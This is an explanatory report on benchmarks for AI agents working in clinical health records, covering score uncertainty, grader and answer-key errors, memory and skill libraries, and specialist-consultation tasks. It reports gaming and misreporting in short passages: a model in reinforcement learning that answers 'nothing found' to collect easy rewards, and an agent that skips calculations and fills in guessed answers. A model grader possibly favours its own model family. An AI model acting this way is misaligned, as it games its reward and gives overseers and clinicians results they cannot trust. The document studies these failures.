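Running each task three times helps less than it might seem. *χ-Bench* has 75 tasks and ran each one three times, for 225 attempts per configuration (a model together with its harness), but three attempts at one task reveal little about other tasks. Its team therefore calculated the margins by bootstrapping, which means drawing 75 tasks at random from the 75, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score many times. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, scored 28.0 percent, with an interval of 19.6 to 36.9. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness scored 20.9 percent, with an interval of 13.3 to 29.3. The intervals overlap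 a good deal, so the test does not clearly establish which agent is better. (A task-by-task comparison might separate them, since both attempted the same tasks.)

A small figure after a "±" can measure the variation between repeated runs. *PhysicianBench* reports GPT-5.5's pass@1 as 46.3 ± 1.2, where 1.2 is the standard deviation between the three runs, which would fit scores of 45, 47 and 47. This shows that the agent gets nearly the same total when it repeats the same 100 tasks, but not how it would do on 100 new ones. Based on the inferred counts above, the interval for new tasks of the same kind is about 38 to 55 percent.

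Margins of error are even wider for subgroups. In kidney and urinary medicine, *PhysicianBench* puts the Claude models ahead of GPT-5.5, 33.3 percent to 29.2 percent. That group has eight tasks, so the difference is one attempt, with 8 successes out of 24 for the Claude models and 7 out of 24 for GPT-5.5.

These intervals also assume that the benchmark's tasks resemble the hospital's, which no formula can guarantee. *χ-Bench* selected its 75 tasks from 523 candidates for quality, variety and length, so they are not a random sample of any hospital's work.

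### Errors by model graders

An exact-match grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but a model grader can misread a note or a rubric, so a clinician usually marks some of the same work as a check. In *χ-Bench*, an independent healthcare worker reviewed nine attempts by the top-scoring agent and agreed with the model grader on 66 of 69 rubric decisions. Agreement was 96 percent, but the kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.706 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kappa is lower because most decisions went the same way, so two markers who ignored the individual cases would have agreed about 85 percent of the time. The reviewer and the model grader agreed in eight of nine cases on whether the whole attempt passed the model-graded part of the test, but nine cases are too few to tell a very good grader from a mediocre one.

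The choice of grader can also change the ranking. The original grader was a Claude model, and the team had a different model, GLM-5.2, mark three configurations again:

| Agent | Score with Claude grader | Score with GLM-5.2 grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.7 | 16.4 |

Under the GLM-5.2 grader, the Claude agent's lead shrank from seven points to one. The Claude grader may have favored its own model family, particularly as Claude Opus 4.7 also drafted the cases and marking schemes. But the GLM agent also lost points under the GLM grader, so GLM-5.2 may just be stricter, and three configurations are too few to tell. A cautious reader would trust only differences of about ten points or more between agents graded this way.

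Model graders do better on some kinds of text. *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries*, a trade news article, describes a medical language model that matched physicians' judgments of record summaries across several specialties while working much faster and more cheaply. Summaries are relatively easy to grade because the grader can check them against the record. There is less evidence from other languages. Few physician-marked test sets exist outside English, so Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built one for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*.

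Physicians also disagree with each other, which limits how well any grader can agree with them. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians marked against written criteria, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. About 82 percent of the disagreement came from the individual case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria did much to predict it. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks, so a few harsh or lenient markers were not the cause. A model grader is therefore likely to agree least with any one physician on borderline answers, where its grade most often decides whether a task passes. Some evaluation packages now include a separate test of the grader. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, for instance, lists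 a "meta" evaluation alongside the evaluations of the models.

### Errors in the answer key

Even a grader that works perfectly can give the wrong score if the reference answer is wrong. The best evidence comes from MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores from patient notes and accepts numbers within 5 percent of the reference. To produce the reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note and scripts calculated the score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked all 1,047 test questions by having five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate each answer without seeing the original. It concluded that at least 27 percent of the reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note.

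The errors had several sources. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible value. One script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, twice. One question required a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

Gemini could have made errors too, and five copies of one model may share the same misunderstanding. Physicians therefore recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers, in most cases without seeing either version. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and the original in 10. Because these were the worst cases, the original key is much more than 20 percent accurate overall, but 13 of the 50 new answers were also wrong by the physicians' calculations. Only one physician checked each question.

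The errors made good models look worse than they were. Four leading models tested in February 2026 scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent against the original key and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected one. Some published model weaknesses may therefore be partly due to errors in the key. For example, models struggled with medical calculations in MedHELM, which includes MedCalc-Bench and which Ye and colleagues count among the evaluations based on the original version. The MedCalc-Bench team has since begun releasing corrected versions.

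Wrong answer keys can also make models worse, because developers use benchmark answers as training rewards. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on their recalculated answers. In the last stage of training, the first copy averaged 38.4 percent on the 50 questions with physicians' answers, and the second averaged 51.9 percent.

Agent benchmarks have had less scrutiny of this kind. *PhysicianBench* has a stronger basis than MedCalc-Bench had, because each task starts from an answer that a specialist wrote for a real patient. A language model helped to draft the task and its checkpoints, and 11 clinicians then reviewed them, spending about 20 minutes on each task per session. Nine of the clinicians work in internal medicine, while the tasks cover 21 specialties, so the reviewers mostly checked that a task was faithful to the specialist's answer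 and did not judge that answer independently. Another specialist might have answered some questions differently, and an agent that gave those answers would fail.

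## Looking up data, placing single orders and searching whole databases

Tasks that ask for a lab value, a count or a single order leave less room for dispute than a specialist's opinion, because a program can usually compute the right answer from the chart. On the best-known set of such tasks, the leading agents failed about 30% in early 2025 and about 6% by mid-2026. Progress has been uneven. One agent answered 51 questions about a database correctly but failed half of the tasks that asked it to find errors in the same kind of data.

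### Twelve models in early 2025

In the first published MedAgentBench results, Jiang and colleagues reported on 12 models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67 percent of the 300 tasks. It did better on query tasks (85.33 percent) than on action tasks (54.00 percent). Its success rate fell as tasks got longer, from 100 percent on one-step tasks to 81.67 percent on two-step tasks and 23.33 percent on tasks of three or more steps.

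Each of the ten task types has 30 tasks, so the percentages fit only one set of counts:

| Tasks | Number (inferred) | Completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 150 | 128 | 22 |
| Action | 150 | 81 | 69 |
| One step | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Two steps | 120 | 98 | 22 |
| Three or more steps | 90 | 21 | 69 |

The failure counts are 22 and 69 whether the tasks are sorted by kind or by length, most likely because the long tasks were all action tasks with a condition attached, like the potassium task. If so, Claude completed every short action task, such as a plain referral, so it could write to the record. Its failures on action tasks came when it had to read a value, decide whether to act, and carry out that decision. In nearly all the potassium and magnesium tasks, the correct decision was to order nothing.

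However, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 scored higher on action tasks than on query tasks. The strict answer format described earlier may partly explain this. A model that reads charts well but formats answers badly loses more points on queries, because the answer is the only thing graded there. The early scores therefore reflect both clinical reasoning and the ability to follow a format, in proportions that vary by model.

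### One model at 45 percent and at 91 percent

Chen and colleagues treated the format and condition problems as faults in the harness, and reworked it around GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025. Besides the new tools and the calculator mentioned earlier, they added a separate tool for submitting the final answer in the right data type, and a longer prompt with examples of good and bad answers. The prompt also includes directions to restate each instruction and plan before acting, and a rule for sentences of the form "if X, then do Y, and also do Z", under which the agent should treat both Y and Z as depending on X. The potassium task is ambiguous on this point. The agent completed 91.0 percent of the tasks.

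The same model, GPT-4.1, did far worse with a plainer set-up in *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), scoring 45.5 percent on a held-out part of MedAgentBench and 0.3 percent on task types set aside entirely. The two teams did not score the same list of tasks, but including the set-aside types would only have lowered the average, so the choice of tasks can't explain the gap. Most of it must come from the prompt and the tools.

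Models from 2026 start from a higher point. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, gave several of them ready-made tools for reading, writing and finishing, and also trained a model of their own:

| Model | Set-up | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Original harness, early 2025 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reworked prompt and tools | 91.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | The same, with memory of past mistakes | 98.0 |
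| Kimi-K2.6 | Ready-made tools, 2026 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ready-made tools, 2026 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ready-made tools, 2026 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ready-made tools, 2026 | 93.7 |
| Cura 1T (Kimi-K2.6 after further training) | Ready-made tools, 2026 | 94.0 |

Near the top of the scale, the score mostly reflects how well an agent's instructions match the test's conventions, so this table is not a reliable ranking of models. GPT-4.1 is generally much weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, yet it scores higher with a prompt tuned to the benchmark.

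Cura 1T's base model also often picked the right clinical action but sent an order with a missing field or a wrong code. The team generated new examples of correct orders for other invented patients and trained on them, which raised the score from 84.7 to 94.3 percent in one round. A second round, which mixed in examples of things the model already did well, reached 96.7 percent. A third round fixed a mistake in the evaluation's configuration and reached 97.3 percent. The released model, which also had to maintain its scores on other medical benchmarks, scored 94.0 percent.

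The training data did not include the benchmark's tasks. But the system that wrote the data first analyzed the model's failures on those tasks, and the team used the scores to help decide which rounds to keep. A model developed this way will tend to score a little higher on the benchmark than on new tasks. The model's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is also small, about one task in 300.

A fairer test of an engineered agent uses tasks its engineers have not seen. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model draft new tasks from two patients' records, and a physician chose the ten most relevant types. In one, the agent must find patients on opioids who have no order for naloxone, the drug that reverses an overdose. In another, it must determine whether a urinary catheter has been in place for more than 48 hours. A team member with no prior knowledge of the tasks ran the agent on them without changing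 it, and it completed 266 of 300, or 88.67 percent.

Some of the 34 failures were trivial. When a patient had no heart rate readings, the agent was marked wrong for answering -1 once instead of once for each of two time windows. Another failure could have harmed a patient. The agent was told to stop all drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by prolonging the QT interval. It canceled one order for ondansetron, a nausea drug, but missed a second that had no drug code and named the drug only in free text. The team thinks clinical agents need to be right more than 95 percent of the time. They also concede that their instructions are more explicit than a busy physician's would be.

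### Memory that helps and memory that does harm

The increase from 91 to 98 percent came from adding notes about failed tasks to the agent's prompt. For up to five failed tasks of each type, a model compared the agent's answer with the correct one and wrote a note of one to three sentences, which stayed in the prompt for all later tasks. In one task, the agent has to find a patient's last hemoglobin A1c and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. The instructions don't cover patients with no result, so the note says to treat a missing result as an old one and order the test.

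This is knowledge about what the person giving the instruction wants, which a new employee would also have to learn. The A1c note also had a wider effect than the team expected. With only that note in its prompt, the agent stopped ordering follow-up potassium tests for patients whose potassium was normal.

Other groups have had trouble reproducing the gain. Moll and colleagues tried the same kind of memory in their own set-up. GPT-4.1 scored 45.3 percent with it and 45.5 percent without it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 47.7 to 35.0 percent. A note that corrects one mistake can cause another, and because nobody tests the notes before adding them, the prompt grows longer and less consistent.

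Their alternative is to test each note first. The system, GRASP, keeps a small library of written skills, each saying when it applies and what to do. After every batch of 48 training tasks, a model reads the failures and proposes up to four edits, which can add, change or delete a skill. GRASP tries each edit on a probe of up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. Let F be the number of formerly failed tasks that the agent now passes, and R the number of formerly passed tasks that it now fails. GRASP accepts an edit only if

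```
(F_new − F_old) − (R_new − R_old) > 0    and    R_new ≤ R_old
```

Suppose the current library gives F = 3 and R = 1. An edit that gives F = 8 and R = 1 passes both tests. An edit that gives F = 12 and R = 3 repairs more tasks on balance, but GRASP rejects it because it breaks two tasks that used to work. This seems the right priority for a clinical system, since staff will have come to rely on what already works.

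With skills, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b improved from 40.6 to 88.8 percent on MedAgentBench, and GPT-4.1 improved from 45.5 to 84.9 percent. On task types absent from training, gpt-oss-120b improved from 8.7 to 56.3 percent. Testing the proposed edits accounts for most of the gain. When the researchers accepted every edit, one at a time, without testing it, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.1 percent, no better than with no skills.

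On the newer tasks from Chen and colleagues, the gains were smaller. Skills raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 61.1 to 76.9 percent but left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged (70.5 percent without them, 70.3 with). The commercial models most often failed because they used up their eight permitted actions paging through long search results, and none of the methods taught them to avoid this.

Stored skills are useful to hospitals that want to run a smaller model on their own computers and keep patient data in house. In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, each with 30 to 32 billion parameters. A larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, reviewed every step of the smaller models' practice runs and wrote general rules that left out patient numbers and server addresses. With these rules, Qwen3-30B's score on MedAgentBench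 rose from 48.7 to 71.3 percent, and the average for the three models rose from 41.2 to 60.9 percent. A rival method that stored the raw text of past attempts lowered the average to 30.4 percent.

The difference seems to come from what the agent retrieves. A successful search looks the same in almost any task, so an agent that looks up past moments resembling the present one will often find advice meant for another task. The system from Yang and colleagues first finds past tasks with similar instructions, then looks for a similar moment within them. When they removed the first stage, Qwen3-30B's score on query tasks fell from 69.3 to 41.3 percent.

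A weaker model can also use rules written by a stronger one. With skills written by GPT-5.4, gpt-oss-120b scored 77.8 percent on the unfamiliar task types, compared with 56.3 percent using skills it wrote itself, but its score on familiar types fell from 88.8 to 76.0 percent. A hospital could in principle let a strong model practice on a simulated copy of its record system, then give the resulting rules, which staff can read and edit, to a model running locally.

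### Questions that run through linked entries

MedAgentBench supplies the codes that the agent needs and rarely requires it to combine many entries. Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) designed *FHIR-AgentBench* to test the harder task of finding information. They started from questions that more than 200 healthcare professionals had contributed to an earlier dataset, kept those about a single patient, and matched them to de-identified MIMIC charts in FHIR format. The 2,931 questions include when a patient's phosphate was last tested and how often a drug was prescribed during the latest hospital stay.

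An average chart in this set has about 9,000 entries and about 3 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), which is too much to read at once. Four fifths of the questions can be answered from two entries or fewer, but the most demanding requires 2,257, and the agent can't tell from the wording how many it will need. About 24 percent of the questions have an empty answer because the chart contains no matching record.

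The errors that Lee and colleagues describe show how much of the difficulty lies in the way records store facts. One question asks how many times a patient was prescribed famotidine, a stomach drug, during the last visit. The agent fetched all 77 medication orders and searched them for the name, but in this data an order doesn't contain the name. It points to a separate entry that does:

```
MedicationRequest                     Medication
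  patient, dose, date                   name: famotidine
  medicationReference  ------------->
```

The agent never followed the pointer and answered 0. The correct answer was 1.

Another agent was asked when a patient's breathing rate first fell below 23 that day. It searched for 9279-1, the standard LOINC code for breathing rate, but the hospital had recorded the measurement under its own code, 220210. The search found nothing, so the agent reported that no such observation existed. A third agent had to count how often staff had recorded the output of a patient's ostomy, a surgical opening that drains into a bag. It searched the procedures, where a clinician might well look first. The hospital files these measurements as observations, so the agent answered 0 when the true count was 68.

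To answer a question about the first hospital visit, an agent must find that visit and then keep only the entries linked to it. Agents often counted every encounter in the chart, including ones nested inside a longer stay, when they should have counted only admissions. Agents also have to handle inconsistent capitalization, since the same drug can appear as "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam".

Lee and colleagues compared five agent designs using o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. A single-turn agent could fetch data only once, while a multi-turn agent could reason about the results and fetch more.

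| Agent design | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Single-turn, writes its own FHIR searches | 25 |
| Single-turn, ready-made retrieval tool | 22 |
| Single-turn, retrieval tool and Python | 33 |
| Multi-turn, retrieval tool | 20 |
| Multi-turn, retrieval tool and Python | 50 |

Access to Python made the biggest difference. The retrieval tool returned every entry of one type, often thousands of them, and the agent could hold only 32,000 tokens at a time. With code, it could sort and count lists too long for it to read. Without code, the multi-turn agent correctly answered 97 percent of the few questions about diagnoses but only 0.7 percent of those about observations, the largest group. The other three models tested in the best design scored between 44 and 47 percent, so in 2025 the choice of tools mattered more than the choice of model.

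### Teaching a small model one server's habits

Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, tested whether an agent could learn these quirks through practice. They gave Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, a retrieval tool, Python and a short prompt. Before training, it answered 19.7 percent of 424 held-out FHIR-AgentBench questions correctly. In the same set-up and without task-specific training, two newer and larger models, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5, scored 51.9 and 58.7 percent, a smaller improvement than their general progress would suggest.

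In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each success, and adjusts itself to make the rewarded behavior more likely. Here the model attempted each question eight times, and a model grader gave each attempt 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. The training method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

```
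advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation
```

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58, so training pushes the model toward the successful attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Two versions of the training that kept such questions reached 62 and 64 percent. When the researchers filtered these questions out, the model reached 77 percent in fewer steps.

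Training also made the model more consistent. Before training, it answered 47.2 percent of the questions correctly at least once in five tries, but its average score was only 19.7. After training, these figures were 79.7 percent and 76.7, so the model nearly always solved the questions it could solve at all. A board-certified physician agreed with the automatic grader on 96 percent of the answers from one run.

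The result shows what an 8-billion-parameter model can learn about one record system. All the questions concern 100 patients on a single server, and Knorr and colleagues say the model learned that server's conventions. They also compared their training recipes on the same 424 questions, which probably inflates the best recipe's score slightly. Even after training, the model only sometimes followed the pointer from a medication order to the drug's name. A hospital that stores drug names differently would presumably have to train the model again. A score of 77 percent is also far too low for clinical use unless a person checks every answer.

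Skills an agent learns on one benchmark can lower its score on another. Moll and colleagues found that skills learned on FHIR-AgentBench raised gpt-oss-120b's score on that benchmark from 51.5 to 58.2 percent, but skills learned on MedAgentBench lowered it to 47.2 percent. Both benchmarks use FHIR, but they differ in how the agent calls its tools, and rules written for one interface led to malformed calls in the other.

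### Getting "nothing found" right by accident

Early in training, the model in the Knorr study learned to answer that the chart contained no matching record. This was the easiest way to earn a reward, because about a quarter of the questions have an empty answer. Its score on those questions fell somewhat as it learned to search properly. An agent that searches badly and finds nothing can still be marked correct when no record exists, which is a weakness of any test that includes missing data.

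Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, built a test at Oracle Health AI that can separate the two. It uses 225 invented patients and produces several versions of each chart. For example, a question might ask whether a patient received a vaccine at their last completed visit. The right answer is "supported" if the chart records the vaccination as completed, "refuted" if it records it as not done, "conflicting evidence" if it holds both records, and "insufficient evidence" if it holds neither. For a strict success, the agent must also cite exactly the right entries and, where the question requires it, have run a complete search.

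FHIR marks a visit that is over as "finished", and "completed" is not a valid visit status. An agent that takes the question's wording literally and searches for completed visits finds none. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 3,600 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt explained this. With the explanation, strict success rose from 40.7 to 51.3 percent, but on questions whose right answer was "insufficient evidence", the share of correct labels fell from 49.2 to 29.3 percent. Without the explanation, agents had often failed to find the visit and answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be correct. With it, they found the visit but often misinterpreted what was there. Both shifts appeared again in a repeat with new patients and a second model.

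Agents also misread records they had found. In one example, the chart listed an HPV vaccination as not done. The agent retrieved and cited the correct entry but still reported conflicting evidence. Status fields like this are easy to overlook and can reverse an entry's meaning. A drug order, for example, does not show that anyone gave the drug.

The finding matters for safety because clinicians often check a record to confirm that something is absent, such as an allergy, an earlier reaction or a blood thinner. An agent that searched the wrong place can give the same answer as one that searched the whole chart, and a score based only on final answers can't distinguish them. Graders can do so by checking the search itself, but among the tests in this section only PatientFlowSynth requires a complete search to pass.

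### Whole databases and raw scans

All the tasks so far concern one patient and a specific request. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, covers a wider range, with 75 tasks in nine categories. The agent works in a computer terminal with raw files and databases, brief instructions and no internet access, and it chooses its own methods. In the version with results from October 2026, six agents each attempted every task once. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most tasks, 43 (57.3 percent). GPT-6-astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 each, GPT-6-sol 31, GPT-5.6-sol 26 and Claude Opus 5 24.

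The overall score depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues chose the tasks. They discarded any category in which every agent passed every task, so the suite leaves out whatever the agents already did perfectly. The results by category are more useful, though each rests on a handful of tasks:

| Category | What the agent must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional record questions | Work out answers to set clinical questions from a database | 6 of 6 (Opus 5.5) |
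| Event and survival prediction | Build a model that matches or beats standard ones | 11 of 11 (GPT-6-astra) |
| Tumor areas on pathology slides | Mark the tumor on a very large image | 9 of 10 (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5) |
| Data-quality auditing | Find all the required errors planted in a database | 4 of 8 (Opus 5.5) |
| CT scans | Label every listed abnormality correctly | 3 of 10 (GPT-6-astra, GPT-6-sol) |
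| MRI scans | Answer questions about the scan | 2 of 10 (GPT-6-astra, Opus 5.5) |

Correcting X-ray reports and choosing tumor slides make up the remaining tasks.

The compositional questions test how workload affects accuracy. Five of the six tasks divide 51 questions among them, and the sixth asks the same 51 at once, so any drop comes from the workload. Opus 5 answered 48 correctly when the questions came in groups and 27 when they came together. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 41 to 37, and Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways.

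According to the logs, Opus 5 fell so far because it left 24 of the calculations undone and filled in whichever answer had been most common in the training examples. It got 27 answers right, as many as the calculations it completed, which suggests that those were all correct and the guesses were all wrong. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which both got all 51 right, split the work among subagents, copies of the model that each do part of it. Opus 5.5 used four and Sonnet 5.5 used six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed at long tasks in early 2025 partly because each step depended on the one before. These 51 questions are more like separate tasks, which newer agents can divide among subagents, so their success here doesn't show that they would manage a long chain of dependent decisions equally well.

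Opus 5.5 answered the questions without guessing, but it passed only half of the audit tasks. An audit also requires querying tables, but nobody tells the agent what to look for. Liu and colleagues planted errors in MIMIC data, such as impossible vital signs, contradictory records and conflicting demographic details, across eight tables totaling more than 800,000 rows. To pass, the agent must find all the required groups of errors. Opus 5.5 checked value ranges, units, duplicates and agreement between tables. In the failed runs that the team examined, the agents' searches were incomplete.

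An agent looking up a value can see when it has the answer, but an agent auditing a database can't tell from the data whether it has missed an error. Many hospital requests are open-ended in the same way. Checking a chart for anything that makes a drug unsafe is more like an audit than like looking up the latest potassium result, so high lookup scores are weak evidence that an agent can do it. The planted errors also follow fixed rules, and real ones may be harder to spot.

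In prediction tasks, unlike audits, an agent can check its work. It receives past patients' records with known outcomes, builds a model, and can test that model on patients it held back. To pass, the model must do at least as well as standard statistical methods built by people. For predicting events, this means ranking patients who had the event above those who did not about as reliably as those methods do. All six agents passed at least 7 of the 11 tasks. Liu and colleagues caution that matching a reference model does not solve clinical prediction, because nobody knows how well outcomes could be predicted from the available records.

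Scans were the hardest material. The fact that they are images doesn't fully explain this, because two agents marked the tumor correctly on nine of ten pathology slides, which are also raw images, with billions of pixels. With the slides, the agents could look at the whole image, zoom in on suspicious regions and mark them. CT and MRI scans consist of many slices through the body, and signs of disease may be faint and spread over several slices. Agents opened the scans and looked at the right sort of slices but still disagreed with the reference labels. The team suspects that the agents struggled to detect subtle abnormalities and combine evidence across slices, though the way the software displayed the images may have contributed.

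The pass marks differ too. An agent passes a pathology task if it scores at least 0.90 out of 1 for overlap with the true tumor area, but on a CT task it fails the whole scan if one of several labels is wrong. An agent that gets most CT findings right can therefore score close to zero. These results are less relevant to work in patient records than the others, because an agent in a patient's chart will usually read the radiologist's written report, not the scan.

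## Long tasks taken from specialist consultations

*PhysicianBench* tests agents on work taken from specialist consultations, such as answering a family doctor's question about a patient's worsening fatigue. The agent has to read the chart, form an opinion, write it down and arrange any follow-up. It is harder to tell when this work is finished than when a task only involves looking up a potassium result. The best of the 12 models that the benchmark's team tested in May 2026 completed fewer than half of the tasks. That score is hard to interpret because an incomplete plan fails just as a wrong one does, and the team did not measure how physicians would do.

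### From a specialist's reply to a graded task

In an electronic consultation, or e-consult, a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient through the record system. The specialist reads the chart and replies with recommended tests, treatment or a referral, which the primary care doctor then acts on. These exchanges are useful for building a benchmark because each one provides a real question, a real chart and an expert's written answer.

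The team started with 185 e-consults and ended with 100 tasks. To qualify, a case had to require at least two steps of reasoning and more than one source of data, such as lab results and notes. The team also rewrote cases to vary the agent's role and setting, so an agent may have to place an order that the original specialist only recommended.

Eleven physicians with 5 to 12 years of experience reviewed the tasks in three stages. First, a physician used a checklist to assess whether the instruction was clear, whether the reasoning was sound, whether the cited values matched the chart, whether any recommended action could cause harm, and whether the solution left out anything a competent clinician would address. Second, a language model turned the physician's comments into specific edits, each with a reason. Third, physicians approved or rejected every edit, and if they rejected one, the task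 went back to the second stage. On average, a task needed at least two rounds of review.

This review should catch unclear instructions and factual slips, though the reviewers did not work out the cases independently. The checklist covers missing elements directly but unnecessary ones only loosely, so the review probably made the marking schemes longer.

The tasks cover 21 specialties, but thinly. Endocrinology and hematology have ten tasks each, while nine specialties have three or fewer, including oncology and rheumatology with one each.

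### One task from message to plan

In the adrenal task, parts of which appeared in earlier sections, the agent plays an endocrinologist. A 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol has sent a message through the patient portal. She is tired, her blood pressure is unstable, her heart rate is high and she has lost her appetite, even though she takes hydrocortisone to replace the missing hormone. The agent must review her history and drugs, judge whether the dose is adequate, and save a plan that covers the dose, lab tests, referrals and what to do if she doesn't improve. The instruction includes some guidance, telling the agent to consider whether the disease is primary or secondary and giving the usual replacement range of 15 to 25 mg a day.

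In the published run, Claude Opus 4.6 found that she was taking 10 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening, and that her heart rate had been between 105 and 127. The *PhysicianBench* website lists the six checkpoints and reports that the agent passed two of them. The paper describes one failure in each of its four categories (retrieval, reasoning, action and documentation), which is enough to work out which two it passed:

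| Checkpoint | What it requires | What the agent did | Result (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | The cause of the disease, current doses, hormone results, and trends in blood pressure and heart rate | Found the diagnosis code but left it out of the plan | Fail |
| Adequacy of the dose | Recognize that 15 mg is at the low end and that the disease is secondary | Recognized the low dose but called the disease primary | Fail |
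| New dose | Specific morning and evening doses, with reasons | Raised the dose to 15 mg and 5 mg | Pass |
| Cardiology referral | An actual referral in the record | Mentioned one in the plan | Fail |
| Contingency plan | What to do if symptoms persist | Included such instructions | Pass |
| Documentation | All the required elements and nothing unsafe | Recommended fludrocortisone | Fail |

The diagnosis was clearly wrong. The agent relied on a high level of renin, a hormone that rises when the body is short of aldosterone. In primary disease, the adrenal glands usually make too little aldosterone, but this patient's level was not low, and valsartan, one of her blood pressure drugs, raises renin by itself. Her drug list also included steroid eye drops. The phone note listed these drops and opioids as causes of her secondary disease. Since her glands still made aldosterone, fludrocortisone,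 which replaces it, could have raised her blood pressure and overloaded her with fluid.

The agent saved this plan and ended the run without ordering anything in it. The team counts the missing referral as a failure of action, but an agent that ordered everything it planned would also have prescribed fludrocortisone, which was unsuitable for this patient. Fixing the ordering problem before the reasoning problem could make an agent like this more dangerous.

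### Results in May 2026

The team gave every model the same plain harness, about 300 lines of code, so that differences in score would come from the models. Each model attempted all 100 tasks three times:

| Model | Pass@1 (percent) | Pass^3 (percent) | Average tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3 | 28 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | 18 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3 | 18 | 16.2 |
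| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 13 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 9 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 18.7 | 6 | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open-weight) | 17.0 | 5 | 42.4 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7 | 6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7 | 2 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7 | 1 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 3 | 30.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3 | 1 | 16.7 |

Scores on short tasks would not have predicted this order. On MedAgentBench, with ready-made tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 91.3 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 89.4 percent. On these long tasks, GPT-5.5 completed nearly eight times as many as Gemini. Gemini also came within a fraction of a point of the top score on the MedQA exam. Some of the gap may come from how well each model suits the plain harness, but a hospital that had chosen a model by its exam or lookup score would have chosen one that did badly on this work.

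The scores also vary by specialty:

| Specialty group | Tasks | GPT-5.5 (percent) | Claude Opus 4.6 (percent) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinology | 13 | 59.0 | 35.9 | 7.7 |
| Digestive system and liver | 14 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 33.3 |
| Cardiology | 6 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| Blood disorders and cancer | 13 | 48.7 | 30.8 | 15.4 |
| Lungs and other | 18 | 48.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
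| Immunology and infections | 12 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 19.4 |
| Psychiatry and neurology | 16 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 14.6 |
| Kidney and urinary | 8 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 12.5 |

The groups are too small to support the team's view that the variation comes from differences in the models' grasp of each specialty. GPT-5.5 tends to solve a given task either every time or never, so its score on a group depends heavily on which tasks are in it. A rough calculation suggests that eight groups of these sizes would differ about this much even if every specialty were equally hard for GPT-5.5. The ranking of specialties by score also differs between models. Endocrinology was GPT-5.5's best group and the worst for both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

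The differences between types of task are more informative, because the groups are larger. The published percentages convert exactly into successful attempts:

| Task type | Tasks | GPT-5.5 successes | Claude Opus 4.6 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and interpretation | 13 | 18 of 39 (46.2%) | 17 of 39 (43.6%) |
| Medication prescribing | 26 | 32 of 78 (41.0%) | 22 of 78 (28.2%) |
| Treatment planning | 27 | 33 of 81 (40.7%) | 17 of 81 (21.0%) |
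| Workup and risk assessment | 34 | 56 of 102 (54.9%) | 39 of 102 (38.2%) |

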